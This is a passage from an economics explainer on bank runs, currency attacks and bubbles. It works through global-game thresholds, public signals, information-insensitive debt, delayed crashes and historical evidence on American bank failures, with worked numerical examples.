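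The 1998 paper gave a wrong formula for the threshold when the errors are very small. The economist Frank Heinemann pointed this out, and Morris and Shin printed a correction in their survey. Under the original formula, having more money did not make speculators more dangerous if their information was very precise, so the 1998 paper concluded that capital controls would do little in that case. The corrected formula includes the share of speculators needed to break the currency. More speculative money lowers that share and raises the threshold, even when information is almost perfect. Larger foreign currency reserves lower the threshold, and they can do so without being spent, because speculators who expect one another to hold back have less reason to attack.

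### Where the threshold lies

A simpler game lets us calculate the threshold in a few lines. Economists use "regime" for any arrangement that stands until enough people act against it, such as a fixed exchange rate, a bank or a government. Suppose a regime of strength s falls if the share of people attacking it is at least s. Attacking costs c, where c is between 0 and 1, and an attacker receives 1 if the regime falls. People who don't attack pay nothing and receive nothing. If s is zero or less, the regime falls even if no one attacks, and if s is above 1, it survives even if everyone does. For values in between, everyone attacking and no one attacking would both be equilibria if everybody knew s.

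Now suppose each person sees s with a private error and has almost no other information. In equilibrium, people attack if their estimates are below some cutoff. A person whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff cannot tell how it ranks among the others. From her point of view, the share of people with lower estimates, who will attack, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the regime needs a share s to bring it down, she gives the attack a probability of 1 − s of succeeding. She is indifferent when this probability equals the cost, so the threshold, written s*, is

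s* = 1 − c.

The algebra gives the same answer without treating s as known. Let x* be the cutoff, σ (sigma) the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ(z) the fraction of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre. Two conditions must hold:

Φ((x* − s*) / σ) = s*

Φ((s* − x*) / σ) = c.

In the first equation, just enough people attack at the threshold to bring the regime down. In the second, a person at the cutoff breaks even because the probability that the regime falls equals the cost of attacking. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, so s* + c = 1.

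For example, if attacking costs 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.4 and the cutoff is about 0.387.

| Strength of the regime | Share needed to bring it down | Share that attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1% | survives |
| 0.45 | 45% | 11% | survives |
| 0.40 | 40% | 40% | just falls |
| 0.35 | 35% | 77% | falls |
| 0.30 | 30% | 96% | falls |

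If a regime's strength fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of people attacking it would rise only from almost zero to 1%. A further fall to 0.3 would raise the share to 96%. If the errors in private information were five times smaller, the same rise from 1% to 96% would occur between strengths of 0.42 and 0.38. More accurate private information therefore makes the collapse more abrupt without moving the threshold.

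A regime with a strength between 0 and 0.4 would survive if people left it alone, but they attack because each expects enough of the others to attack. Between 0.4 and 1, people could profit by bringing the regime down together, but hardly anyone tries. Diamond and Dybvig's model allowed both calm and panic throughout these two ranges. Here the cost of attacking sets the threshold between them. If the cost drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and a regime with a strength of 0.45 that was safe before will fall, although its strength has not changed.

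In another of Morris and Shin's examples, many lenders decide whether to renew a loan to the same project. A lender who refuses receives the collateral (the asset pledged against the loan), while one who renews gets $1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. More valuable collateral reduces the loss to a lender who refuses, but it also makes refusing more attractive to all the lenders, so the project fails in conditions it would otherwise have survived. The second effect can outweigh the first and leave all the lenders worse off. With the figures Morris and Shin use, a claim to $1 is worth about 50 cents when there is almost no collateral, but about 22 cents when the collateral is worth 20 cents.

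### Bank runs with a calculable probability

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, added private errors in depositors' information to Diamond and Dybvig's model. The bank's investment, which was riskless in the original model, now pays a good return or nothing, and the probability of the good return rises with the strength of the economy. Each depositor receives a slightly different estimate of that strength. A low estimate gives a patient depositor two reasons to withdraw, since it suggests that the investment may fail and that other depositors have probably received low estimates too.

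The reasoning again needs two extremes at which a depositor's best choice does not depend on what the others do. At the lower extreme, the investment is very likely to fail, so a patient depositor withdraws even if all the other patient depositors wait. For the upper extreme, Goldstein and Pauzner had to add the assumption that in an exceptionally strong economy the investment pays its full return early, so the bank can meet every withdrawal and still pay those who wait. They note that a large outside investor willing to buy the bank would serve the same purpose. Such a buyer seems plausible for a single bank, but less so in a worldwide crisis, when everyone who might have supplied money has already done so.

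Their game was harder to solve than the currency game, where each additional attacker always increases the others' incentive to attack. In Diamond's bank, each withdrawal gives the others more reason to withdraw until the money runs out after the seventy-eighth. Beyond that point, anyone who waits gets nothing however many others withdraw, and a longer queue reduces the chance of being paid today. The incentive to run therefore peaks and then weakens, so the usual proof fails.

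Goldstein and Pauzner proved that the game has one equilibrium under a weaker condition. As long as waiting is still the better choice, each additional withdrawal makes it less attractive, so a patient depositor's best choice switches from waiting to withdrawing only once as withdrawals increase. Their proof assumes that errors in depositors' estimates are spread evenly over a small range instead of along a bell curve. In the equilibrium, patient depositors withdraw if their estimates are below a threshold and wait if they are above it. A patient depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold considers every share of withdrawals equally likely, from the share of impatient depositors up to everyone.

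The following illustrative figures are calculated from Goldstein and Pauzner's condition for a bank like Diamond's. The example keeps Diamond's figures, including the quarter of depositors who need their money early, but each dollar invested becomes $2 only if the investment succeeds and nothing if it fails. The probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and the depositors' errors are tiny. To keep the arithmetic simple, patient depositors care only about their average payoff, although Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors also dislike risk.

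| Early payment | Patient depositors withdraw whatever others do if success is less likely than | They run if success is less likely than | Probability of a run | Probability of a panic run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| $1.05 | 53% | 66% | 31% | 24% |
| $1.10 | 57% | 80% | 60% | 46% |
| $1.15 | 61% | 95% | 89% | 68% |

At the bank that pays $1.10 early, if the investment has less than a 57% chance of success, patient depositors would withdraw even if they knew that all the others would wait. That run would happen without any panic. Between 57% and 80%, each of them would rather wait if the others did, and they run only because they expect a run. Goldstein and Pauzner call these runs panic-based. The fundamentals still determine when panic-based runs happen, by coordinating what depositors expect of one another.

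In this model, runs follow bad economic news and also come from self-fulfilling fear. Finding bad news before a run therefore doesn't prove that the bank was beyond saving. That would also require knowing whether depositors would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay, which is much harder to observe.

The table also shows how quickly this bank becomes fragile as the early payment rises. A higher payment makes withdrawing more attractive and leaves less for those who wait. Each depositor knows that the others face the same choice, which adds to the incentive to run. At Diamond's payment of $1.28, patient depositors in this example would run even if the investment were certain to pay $2. If every share of withdrawals from 25% to 100% is equally likely, withdrawing brings $1.24 on average and waiting only 89 cents. In the original model, $1.28 is the best offer only under the assumption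 that the calm equilibrium prevails.

Nevertheless, Goldstein and Pauzner prove that a bank should usually pay somewhat more than $1, provided that conditions bad enough to justify stopping the investment are rare. A small increase above $1 gives depositors valuable insurance against an urgent need, and the additional runs it causes do little harm because they occur only when the investment was hardly worth continuing. As the payment rises further, runs destroy investments with better prospects, so the best payment is lower than it would be if runs never happened. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, the probability of a run follows from the terms the bank offers, whereas Peck and Shell had to assume it.

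### Public news

So far everyone has relied on private information. Morris and Shin expected public information to calm a currency market, because it can restore the common knowledge that errors in private information destroy. They recommended prominent announcements, ideally like one made at a town meeting. They argued that the publicity around the Clinton administration's announcement of a $40 billion rescue package for Mexico did more to steady the peso than the amount of money.

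Publicity has a less convenient effect as well. If public information is precise enough compared with private information, two stable outcomes become possible again. Economists measure the precision of a signal as one divided by the square of its standard deviation, so halving the typical error quadruples the precision. Let α (alpha) be the precision of a public estimate of the regime's strength and β (beta) the precision of each private one. With bell-curve errors, the regime-change game is certain to have a single outcome only if

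α / √β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5.

This limit comes from adding the public estimate, y, to the two conditions given earlier. The threshold must then satisfy

α(s* − y) − √β Φ⁻¹(s*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. As s* rises, the first term on the left rises at the rate α, while the second pulls the total down at a rate of at least √β × √(2π). If α is no larger than that, the left side never turns upwards, and only one value of s* solves the equation. If α is larger, the left side falls, rises and falls again, so for some public estimates there are three solutions.

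In the earlier illustration, private errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, so β is 400 and its square root is 20. A public estimate with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a precision of 25. The ratio of that precision to the square root of β is 1.25, and there is still a single outcome. If the public estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.1, its precision rises to 100 and the ratio to 5. If this better estimate puts the regime's strength at 0.45, the equation gives thresholds of about 0.01, 0.51 and 0.99. The middle one is unstable. With a threshold of 0.01, the regime falls only if it has almost no strength, while with a threshold of 0.99 it falls unless it is nearly invulnerable. The public estimate is still less accurate than each person's private information, but it is accurate enough to make the outcome unpredictable.

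Even where there is a single outcome, people react to public news more strongly than its content warrants. In the example with the less accurate public estimate, suppose the regime's true strength is 0.40 and the public estimate drops from 0.45 to 0.35. Each person's opinion of the regime falls by only 0.006, because she gives the public estimate a weight of 6% beside her own. But the threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.44, which is above the regime's true strength. The share of people who attack rises from 8% to 75%, and a regime that would have survived falls. Most of the change comes from what people now expect of one another, since each person knows that everyone has seen the worse estimate and is taking into account that others have seen it too.

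Morris and Shin call the additional effect the publicity multiplier. In their model, it is largest just before more than one outcome becomes possible. They suggest it may explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central bank repeats a well-known position, and why a briefing on a conference call with hundreds of participants moves a market more than the same briefing given to each person privately. Such a reaction would be rational, because people who hear news in public also learn what the others have heard.

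For evidence beyond anecdote, they cite the economist Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer during the game. Chwe reasoned that a huge shared audience should be worth more to sellers of "social" products, which people prefer to buy when others buy them too. Examples are a new type of computer or a beer to drink with friends, but not batteries. He found that sellers of social products were the ones paying the premium. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the study measured what advertisers were willing to pay, not how viewers reasoned.

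A government that speaks publicly to stop a run therefore takes a risk. A convincing announcement of strength can lower the threshold and save an institution whose condition is unchanged. A statement that sounds evasive can raise the threshold just as quickly and bring the institution down, even if few listeners change their own opinion of it much.

### Prices and policies as public signals

The single outcome depends on public information staying imprecise, but a real crisis produces a great deal of public information that people watch. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) adds a financial market to a coordination game of this kind. Traders act on their private information, so the market price combines what they know, and everybody can see it. As private information becomes more accurate, so does the price. Angeletos and Werning found that several outcomes are therefore always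 possible when errors in private information are small, whereas the earlier models had found only one outcome in that case.

The limit of 2.5 helps to explain the reversal. Suppose the error in the price is always three times the error in each person's private information. If private errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the price error has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the ratio is 2.2, just low enough for a single outcome. Halving both errors quadruples the precision of the price but only doubles the square root of private precision. The ratio rises to 4.4, and the game can again have two stable outcomes. Further improvements in private information raise the ratio further.

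Even if a bank has no traded price, its depositors can see a queue or hear that others are moving their money. Angeletos and Werning obtained similar results in a model where people observe one another's actions. The objection therefore applies to the kind of run that began at Toyokawa as well as to attacks on a currency. The private errors fix the threshold only if they stay private, and during a run people's actions reveal what they have seen.

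In a 2006 paper, Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan studied how policy interventions can also reveal what policymakers know. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates to protect its currency. The increase makes an attack more expensive, but it also shows every speculator that the bank thinks the currency needs protection. Whether it deters them depends partly on how each expects the others to interpret it, and more than one interpretation may be self-fulfilling.

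Even in the example with the more accurate public estimate, two stable outcomes are possible only if that estimate lies between about 0.30 and 0.59. Outside that range, the threshold is again unique. An analyst could not predict what would happen to a regime with a middling reputation, but could still distinguish it from one that everybody knows to be strong.

In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list the objection about prices among the main criticisms of the theory and add a more basic one: nobody has established what the noisy signals correspond to in real life. An experimenter can set the size of the errors in a laboratory, but no one can measure how precisely depositors at an actual bank judge its loans, so it is hard to say which side of the 2.5 limit any real crisis falls on. Morris and Shin also derive two other sufficient conditions for a single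 outcome, neither of which refers to the precision of public and private signals.

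## Why weakness can last after some people know of it

The run threshold in a global game determines which banks and currencies collapse, but not when. In the basic game people choose only once, so a bank or currency that is too weak falls as soon as they choose. In practice, weakness can last for years, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Economists have modelled several ways this can happen, including cases where nobody finds the weakness and cases where many people find it but do nothing for a while.

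### Debt that nobody inspects

In *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2019), Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom argue that people design some debt so that nobody will want to investigate it. Short-term debt that serves almost as money has to change hands without disputes over its value. It works best when it is information-insensitive, meaning that its value hardly depends on anything a holder could find out. Someone who has lent $100 against a house worth about $150 does not care whether the exact figure is $140 or $160, because the house covers the loan either way. A part-owner of the house would care, because the value of her share depends on that figure.

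Ignorance about the collateral doesn't harm this kind of trade as long as everyone is equally ignorant. But if one holder might have investigated the collateral, anyone buying the debt from her has to wonder whether she is selling because of what she found.

Suppose a lender can advance $100 against collateral that is either good, in which case she gets her money back, or worthless. She can have it inspected for $3. If there is a 1% chance that the collateral is bad, an inspection saves her only $1 on average, so neither she nor any other lender pays for one. If the chance is 5%, an inspection saves $5 on average and they all inspect. The threshold is 3%, so a rise from 1% to 2.9% would not change the lenders' behaviour, but a further rise to 3.1% would lead them all to inspect.

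Gorton and Ordonez (2014) explain in *Collateral Crises* why a long calm makes this switch more damaging. In their model, firms borrow against land whose value nobody can learn without paying. Araujo and colleagues (2020) point out that the land stands for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans).

In an invented example, lenders have just inspected a hundred plots of land and found two bad ones, whose owners cannot borrow. Each year a tenth of the plots change. Lenders can see that a plot has changed but not how, and they know that 2% of changed plots are bad. That is below the 3% that would justify an inspection, so they lend against every changed plot without inspecting it. Firms with bad land can now borrow too, and credit expands.

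Suppose news arrives that 2% of all good plots have gone bad. A plot that lenders knew to be good now has a 2% chance of being bad, and they still don't inspect it. For a plot of unknown quality, the chance rises from 2% to almost 4%, so lenders inspect it.

| Years since the last inspection | Plots of known quality | Plots that lenders inspect after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 59 | 41 |
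| 10 | 35 | 65 |
| 20 | 12 | 88 |

Before the news, about 2% of the land is bad every year, but lenders know much less about which plots are bad in the twentieth year than in the first. In an early version of the paper, Ordonez and Gorton (2011) stated that, in general, the longer an economy goes without inspections, the smaller the share of collateral whose quality anyone knows. A small piece of bad news that would have almost no effect after a short calm can therefore disrupt most lending after a long one. In slides from 2012, Gorton and Ordonez listed among the facts about financial crises that they are sudden, that the shocks behind them need not be large, and that longer credit booms precede deeper recessions.

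Lenders can also respond to bad news by lending less. In *Ignorance Debt and Financial Crises* (2021), people keep loans below the expected value of the collateral so that nobody has a reason to inspect it. With an inspection cost of $3, the largest loan that avoids an inspection is $100 when the chance of bad collateral is 3%, $75 when it is 4% and $60 when it is 5%. If good collateral is worth $100 and bad collateral is worth nothing, a rise from 3% to 4% lowers the expected value by about 1%, from $97 to $96, but lowers the loan limit by a quarter.

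The switch in these examples is perfectly sharp partly because every lender has the same inspection cost. If costs were spread evenly from $1 to $10, about 22% of lenders would inspect at a 3% chance of bad collateral and 33% at 4%, so inspections would spread gradually. But in Dang and colleagues' account, a crisis can begin without everyone investigating. Once traders doubt the collateral enough to suspect that some others may be acquiring private information, a few inspectors, or the mere suspicion of them, could unsettle everyone else.

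Making lenders inspect more often would shorten the period of ignorance, but it would also prevent some borrowing that depends on that ignorance. Gorton and Ordonez find that a planner acting for the whole economy would produce more information than lenders do on their own, but would not always choose to eliminate the fragility.

### Waiting for the others to sell

People can know of a weakness and still leave their money where it is. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) study professional traders who know that an asset's price is too high. Together the traders have enough money to bring the price down, but they keep holding the asset because its price is still rising.

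The price starts to exceed the asset's real value on a date nobody knows. From then on, professional traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none can tell how many discovered it before her. Less sophisticated investors keep buying, which holds the price up until a certain share of the professionals have sold, and then it crashes. A trader who sells just before the crash does best. One who sells as soon as she learns of the problem misses the remaining gains, and one who still holds the asset when the price crashes loses all the gains from the overpricing.

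Suppose the traders make their discovery at an even rate over 10 months, the price crashes once 30% of them have sold, and each waits 4 months before selling. It takes 3 months for the first 30% to find out and 4 more for the last of them to sell:

month of collapse = window × share needed + wait = 10 × 0.3 + 4 = 7.

| Months since the overpricing began | Traders who know | Traders who have sold |
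|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | none |
| 4 | 40% | none |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 30%, and the price crashes |

From month 3 onwards, enough traders know of the overpricing to end it. By month 7, more than twice that many know, and 40% of all traders still hold the asset even though they know it is overpriced.

A wait of 4 months can be the best choice for each of them. Consider a trader who has waited that long. The price has not crashed, so the overpricing began at most 3 months before she learned of it. If the others also wait 4 months, the crash will come at some point in the next 3 months. With each start date about equally likely, she faces a chance of roughly one in three per month that it comes now. Let h be that chance, b the share of the price that a crash would wipe out, g the monthly growth of the price and r the interest on a safe investment. She should sell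 when

h × b = g − r,

that is, when the expected loss from staying equals the extra return. If the asset earns 2% a month more than a safe investment, she sells when the bubble makes up 6% of the price, because a third of 6% is 2%. A 4-month wait is therefore right if the bubble takes 7 months to reach that size. The crash could also come earlier in her wait, but the chance in any one month is smaller then. When she first learns of the overpricing, the crash could come at any time in the next 7 months. A one-in-seven chance of losing 6% costs her less than 1% a month on average, so she holds on for the extra 2%.

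By this calculation, the size of the bubble when it bursts is the extra monthly return times the number of months traders take to find out times the share of traders who must sell to burst it. If traders took 20 months to find out instead of 10, the bubble would grow to 12% of the price. Abreu and Brunnermeier's exact formula gives slightly smaller figures because they assume that early start dates are more likely than late ones. They also show that if awareness spreads slowly enough, the traders never burst the bubble. It keeps growing until it reaches the largest size it can sustain, long after every professional knows about it.

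Their account fits how Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, described holding internet stocks he knew were overvalued. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. Avoiding these stocks was no safer for a manager's career. The Tiger hedge fund refused to buy technology stocks and closed the same year because its returns could not keep up. These cases illustrate the incentive to hold overvalued stocks, but two cases are too few to show how common it is.

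During the delay, the overpricing never becomes common knowledge. In the example, 30% of traders know of it at month 3, but the last of them to find out can't tell whether she was the first. She can't be sure that 30% know until month 6. It would take until month 9, two months after the crash, for 30% to know that 30% know that 30% know. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bubbles and Crashes*, describes what would happen if everyone knew the start date and the latest date on which the bubble could end. Each trader would want to sell just before that date, which would make the crash come earlier, so each would want to sell earlier still. Repeating this reasoning would move the crash back to the day the overpricing began, so no bubble could form.

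The result therefore depends heavily on staggered awareness. Brunnermeier notes in slides on the model that without it, competition between the traders dominates and the bubble bursts immediately. The delay shrinks gradually as the traders find out closer together. If they found out over 1 month instead of 10, the bubble in the example would burst when it made up 0.6% of the price. This differs from a global game, where even a tiny private error can turn two possible outcomes into one. To explain a delay of years with this model alone, one must believe that informed people notice the problem at widely different times, or that they profit a great deal from staying.

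Abreu and Brunnermeier suggest bank runs as another use for their model, but most depositors lack the second motive. An account at a doubtful bank pays about the same interest as one elsewhere. If staying earned a depositor only 0.1% a month more, she should leave once a failure would cost her more than 0.3% of her money, given the same one-in-three chance of failure. The model fits investors who earn high returns until the collapse better than it fits ordinary savers.

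Szkup (2011), in his slides on *Bubbles and Crashes*, points out another assumption, that the price path is fixed in advance rather than set by trading. The price keeps rising, unaffected by early sales, until the needed share of traders have sold. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge that if the price fell steadily as traders sold, traders could immediately tell when the overpricing began. They expect their main results to hold in a more realistic market, where random price movements would hide the early sales, but they do not prove it.

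Traders can also use public news to time their exit, even news that has no bearing on the asset's value. Suppose that in the example they sell on a market scare only if they have known of the overpricing for at least a month. A scare in month 5 would prompt 40% of them to sell, and the price would crash two months early. A scare in month 3 would prompt only 20% to sell, too few to cause a crash. Everyone would then learn that the overpricing had started recently, those who had sold would buy back, and the failed sell-off would strengthen the bubble for a time.

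Traders cannot coordinate their selling on a date that everyone can foresee. If they agreed to sell on Friday 13 April 2001, one of Abreu and Brunnermeier's examples, each would want to sell the day before. Unexpected events matter only if traders expect one another to respond. In the 1980s traders reacted to trade figures, but in the late 1990s they ignored them and followed the statements of Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve. The model is consistent with both habits, and also with traders ignoring every such event. An observer therefore cannot use it to predict which news will end the delay.

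### After a failed attack

When a currency survives an attack, people learn that it is not as weak as it might have been. Angeletos and colleagues add this learning to the regime-change game by letting people attack repeatedly for as long as the regime stands. In the main version, the regime's strength never changes, but in each period everyone receives a new private estimate of it and knows that the regime has survived so far.

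The earlier regime has an attack cost of 0.6, private errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a less accurate public estimate of 0.45, which together put the threshold at 0.35. If its actual strength is 0.37, 21% of people attack in the first period, and the regime survives because bringing it down would have taken 37%. Everyone then knows that its strength is above 0.35.

A second attack could succeed only if more people joined, including some with better impressions of the regime. The most hesitant of them would join only if she thought the attack at least 60% likely to succeed, since attacking takes 0.6 off her payoff. In the model with these figures, she would put the chance at 54% at most, however large the attack. So if nobody learns anything new, nobody attacks again, even though the regime is exactly as weak as it was when a fifth of the population attacked it.

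The quiet lasts until people have learned enough on their own to rely less on the fact that the regime survived, so it lasts longer when private information arrives more slowly. In this example, the typical private error has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.014, which takes roughly a dozen independent estimates as good as the first. A second attack then becomes possible, and it would bring down any regime with strength below about 0.39, including this one. Angeletos and colleagues call the quiet period a phase of tranquillity and the period when an attack is possible a phase of distress.

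During distress an attack can happen but need not, because people who expect no attack have no reason to start one. A regime's strength can therefore predict whether it will fall, but not when. As private estimates improve, the threshold for later attacks approaches 0.4. A regime stronger than 0.4 will survive every attack. One with strength between 0.35 and 0.4 will remain vulnerable to an attack that could come soon or much later.

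People's initial opinion of a regime also affects when it is most at risk. A regime with a poor reputation is most at risk at the start. If the public estimate had been 0.35 instead of 0.45, the first attack would have brought down every regime weaker than 0.44, and any survivor would be too strong for a second attack, however much people later learned about it. A well-regarded regime may be most at risk after years of calm.

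A bank's strength changes, so its survival last year is poor evidence about loans that have gone bad since. Angeletos and colleagues examine this objection. If everyone can see the changes, the phases remain, but a decline can end the quiet, and a large enough decline makes an attack inevitable. If the changes are hidden but small, the results still hold. With larger hidden changes, surviving an attack reassures people less, and those with the worst impressions may attack in every period. The argument therefore applies better when people doubt an institution's basic character, such as a central bank's willingness to defend its currency, than when an institution's assets can deteriorate in a few months.

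Public information can also shorten the time between attacks. In this model, bad enough public news can make another attack possible in any period. If people can also see roughly how many took part in a failed attack, a large turnout may convince them that the regime only just survived, and a second attack can follow immediately. *Coordination and Social Learning* studies a related game in which players learn publicly from one another and overreact to what they learn because they want to act together.

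A central bank can prolong the calm by raising interest rates. But as speculators become better informed, it may have to keep raising them until the harm from high rates outweighs the benefit of keeping the currency peg. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that some defences may postpone a crisis without preventing it.

### Declines that everyone can see

Some delays occur without ignorance or disagreement. In Morris and Shin (1998), *A Theory of the Onset of Currency Attacks*, a currency's strength changes at random, and everybody learns its value at the end of each period. According to Angeletos and colleagues, this makes the model a series of nearly separate one-period games, each with a single outcome. People learn nothing lasting when the currency survives an attack, because they would have learned its strength anyway. The attack comes when strength falls below a threshold, and the delay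 is the time it takes to fall that far. Strength therefore determines both the date of the attack and its outcome, whereas the model of Angeletos and colleagues does not determine the date.

He and Xiong (2012), in *Dynamic Debt Runs*, find a threshold of this kind for a firm that borrows from many lenders at different times. Firms spread out their repayment dates so that they never have to repay everyone at once, but He and Xiong point out that this creates a new problem. If a firm borrows for a year at a time, with a twelfth of its loans falling due each month, a lender who renews in March cannot leave until the following March, and every other lender will have a chance to leave before then. She therefore has to judge whether they will renew as well as whether the firm is sound.

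In the working-paper version of *Dynamic Debt Runs*, this fear leads each lender to run ahead of the others even while the firm is still solvent. The model produces a single threshold without private errors, and everybody can see the firm's condition. *Funding Liquidity, Debt Tenor Structure, and Creditor's Belief* (Liang, Lütkebohmert and Wei, 2012) also derives a unique threshold when it combines insolvency risk with run risk. In the imagined firm, lenders who want to leave have to wait their turn, so a run that a bank's depositors could complete in two days would take months.

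He and Xiong find that temporarily keeping such a firm alive during a run can make runs worse if the firm's condition fluctuates enough.

### What an observer would see beforehand

The models differ in what they predict shortly before a collapse.

| Model | What an observer would see | What could start the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Ordonez | Growing credit and hardly any inspection | Modest bad news about collateral |
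| Abreu and Brunnermeier | A rising price that most professionals know is too high | The end of enough traders' waits, or news of little importance |
| Angeletos and colleagues | A failed attack followed by quiet | New information, or a shift in what people expect of one another |
| Morris and Shin on onset | A public decline with no serious attack so far | One more small decline |
| He and Xiong | A public decline while lenders still renew | One more small decline, after which lenders leave as their loans fall due |

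After a collapse, investigators often find that somebody had known. How many people knew and what they did with their own money are more useful for telling these explanations apart. If lenders had not looked, few of them would have had detailed information, and they would have been as exposed as everyone else. Under Abreu and Brunnermeier's explanation, some informed traders would have sold in the preceding months while others knowingly stayed invested. Under Angeletos and colleagues' model, some people would have attacked earlier, failed and given up.

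A quiet period is also weak evidence of safety in most of these models. In the lending example, inspections are equally rare whether the chance of bad collateral is 1% or 2.9%. In the bubble example, the price rises smoothly until the day it crashes. Surviving an attack is better evidence because it rules out the lowest levels of strength, but the regime with a strength of 0.37 survived an attack and could still fall.

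Whether a frank public warning would start a run depends on why one has not started already. Of these explanations, only Abreu and Brunnermeier's requires that people lack a shared starting point, so publicly announcing when the overpricing began would remove the delay. In the models of visible decline, everyone already has the relevant information, and repeating it would change nothing unless the announcement also changed the fundamentals or the cost of leaving. For lenders who have never inspected their collateral, a public warning matters if it raises their estimate of the risk enough to make inspection worth the cost.

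## What the evidence says about weakness and panic

Theories of bank runs differ on which banks fail. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a panic can bring down a sound bank, so it should be hard to tell from banks' accounts beforehand which ones will fail. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, runs hit only weak banks, though some of those banks would have survived if depositors had stayed. A third possibility is that most failed banks were insolvent anyway and the run merely closed them. The best place to compare these explanations is the United States before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, because thousands of banks published accounts and depositors who stayed too long could lose their savings.

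### Panics and bad news before 1914

Gorton (1986), in *Banking panics and business cycles*, used a century of newly assembled data to test competing explanations of American panics. He found that between 1865 and 1914 a panic came whenever business failures, a leading indicator of recession, reached a certain level. Business failures tend to precede losses on bank loans. Gorton concluded that the panics happened because depositors revised their view of the risk as new information arrived, and not at random. The panics of the 1930s did not follow the same pattern.

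Global games predict a threshold, and Gorton found one, but his was a level of public news about the whole economy, and his result doesn't depend on private errors. Self-fulfilling runs could also cluster in bad years, as Ennis pointed out, though they wouldn't happen every time the news crossed a threshold. The sample is also small. Gorton's later work with Charles Calomiris on the same period used six panic years, and a threshold fitted to so few cases could be partly due to luck.

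Evidence from other countries is similar. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) cites a study of banking crises in 46 countries since 1870, which found that bank shares had fallen substantially before panics began.

The economist George Selgin makes a more basic objection in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that Diamond and Dybvig modeled a legend about American banking. Many American banks failed before the Civil War, but Selgin blames regulations that kept banks from opening branches and made them buy doubtful securities before issuing currency. He quotes Gorton and Andrew Winton's remark that "Panics simply are not a feature of most economies that have banks."

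Selgin also examines three episodes from 1982 that Diamond and Dybvig mentioned as motivation. Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma had made notoriously bad loans. Abilene National Bank in Texas suffered a run after news of its large loan losses got out, and Hartford Federal Savings and Loan suffered one after a newspaper correctly reported a record loss of $7.3 million. All three cases can be explained without sheer panic. At Hartford even insured depositors ran, which counts against the claim that insurance removes the reason to run.

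For the national crisis of early 1933, Selgin follows Barry Wigmore, who argued that people withdrew money from banks they considered sound because they expected President Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold instead. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began to run short of gold. If Wigmore is right, people feared for the dollar rather than for their banks, but they still had reason to hurry if they expected others to take the gold first. The episode therefore resembles Morris and Shin's currency attacks more than Diamond and Dybvig's bank run.

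Selgin's history is a strong argument against the view that unregulated banks normally suffer self-fulfilling runs. It doesn't refute the model's narrower point that such runs can happen.

### Failures in the Depression

About 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression. Friedman and Schwartz argued in 1963 that many had been solvent and failed because of "self-justifying" runs. Friedman's best-known example was the Bank of the United States, which closed in December 1930. He called it a "perfectly good bank", but later scholars disagreed. The bank had expanded rapidly in the 1920s, lent heavily on property in a falling market, made loans to insiders and used fraud to hide its condition. Examiners knew of these problems well before it closed.

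Calomiris and Joseph Mason used data on individual banks to examine the dispute. In a 1997 study of the Chicago panic of June 1932, they compared the banks that failed with those that survived. Depositors had run on solvent and insolvent banks alike, but the banks that failed had weaker balance sheets and share values, and had relied more on expensive borrowing even before the panic. Calomiris and Mason concluded that the general run had not caused any solvent bank in Chicago to fail. Their 2003 study covered failures throughout the Depression. According to Correia and colleagues, it found that most failed banks had visible weaknesses and that panics mainly made them fail sooner.

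That is strong evidence against indiscriminate panic, but weaker evidence against Goldstein and Pauzner's model, in which panics also strike weak banks. Gary Richardson's 2007 study of the Federal Reserve Board's records for 1929 to 1933 also suggests that panic played some part. Losses on assets were the main source of distress in those records, but a shortage of cash seems to have mattered more than in most other periods of American history.

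### How far ahead failure was visible

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) widened the comparison to 160 years. It uses balance sheets for about 37,000 banks, of which 5,120 failed. Before the Second World War, the data cover only national (federally chartered) banks, whose share of the market fell from about 80% in the 1870s to 45% in the 1930s.

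The typical failing bank declined for a long time before it failed. Its assets, adjusted for inflation, grew by about a third between ten and three years before failure, then shrank. Bad loans mounted and profits fell. It relied increasingly on what Correia and colleagues call noncore funding, meaning time deposits and borrowing that cost more than ordinary deposits.

To measure how well these signs predicted failure, they gave every bank a risk score based only on earlier data. They then calculated, in effect, how often a bank that later failed had a higher score than one that did not. Guessing would give 50%.

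| Failure within | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% | 94% |
| 3 years | 81% | 87% |
| 5 years | 78% | 80% |

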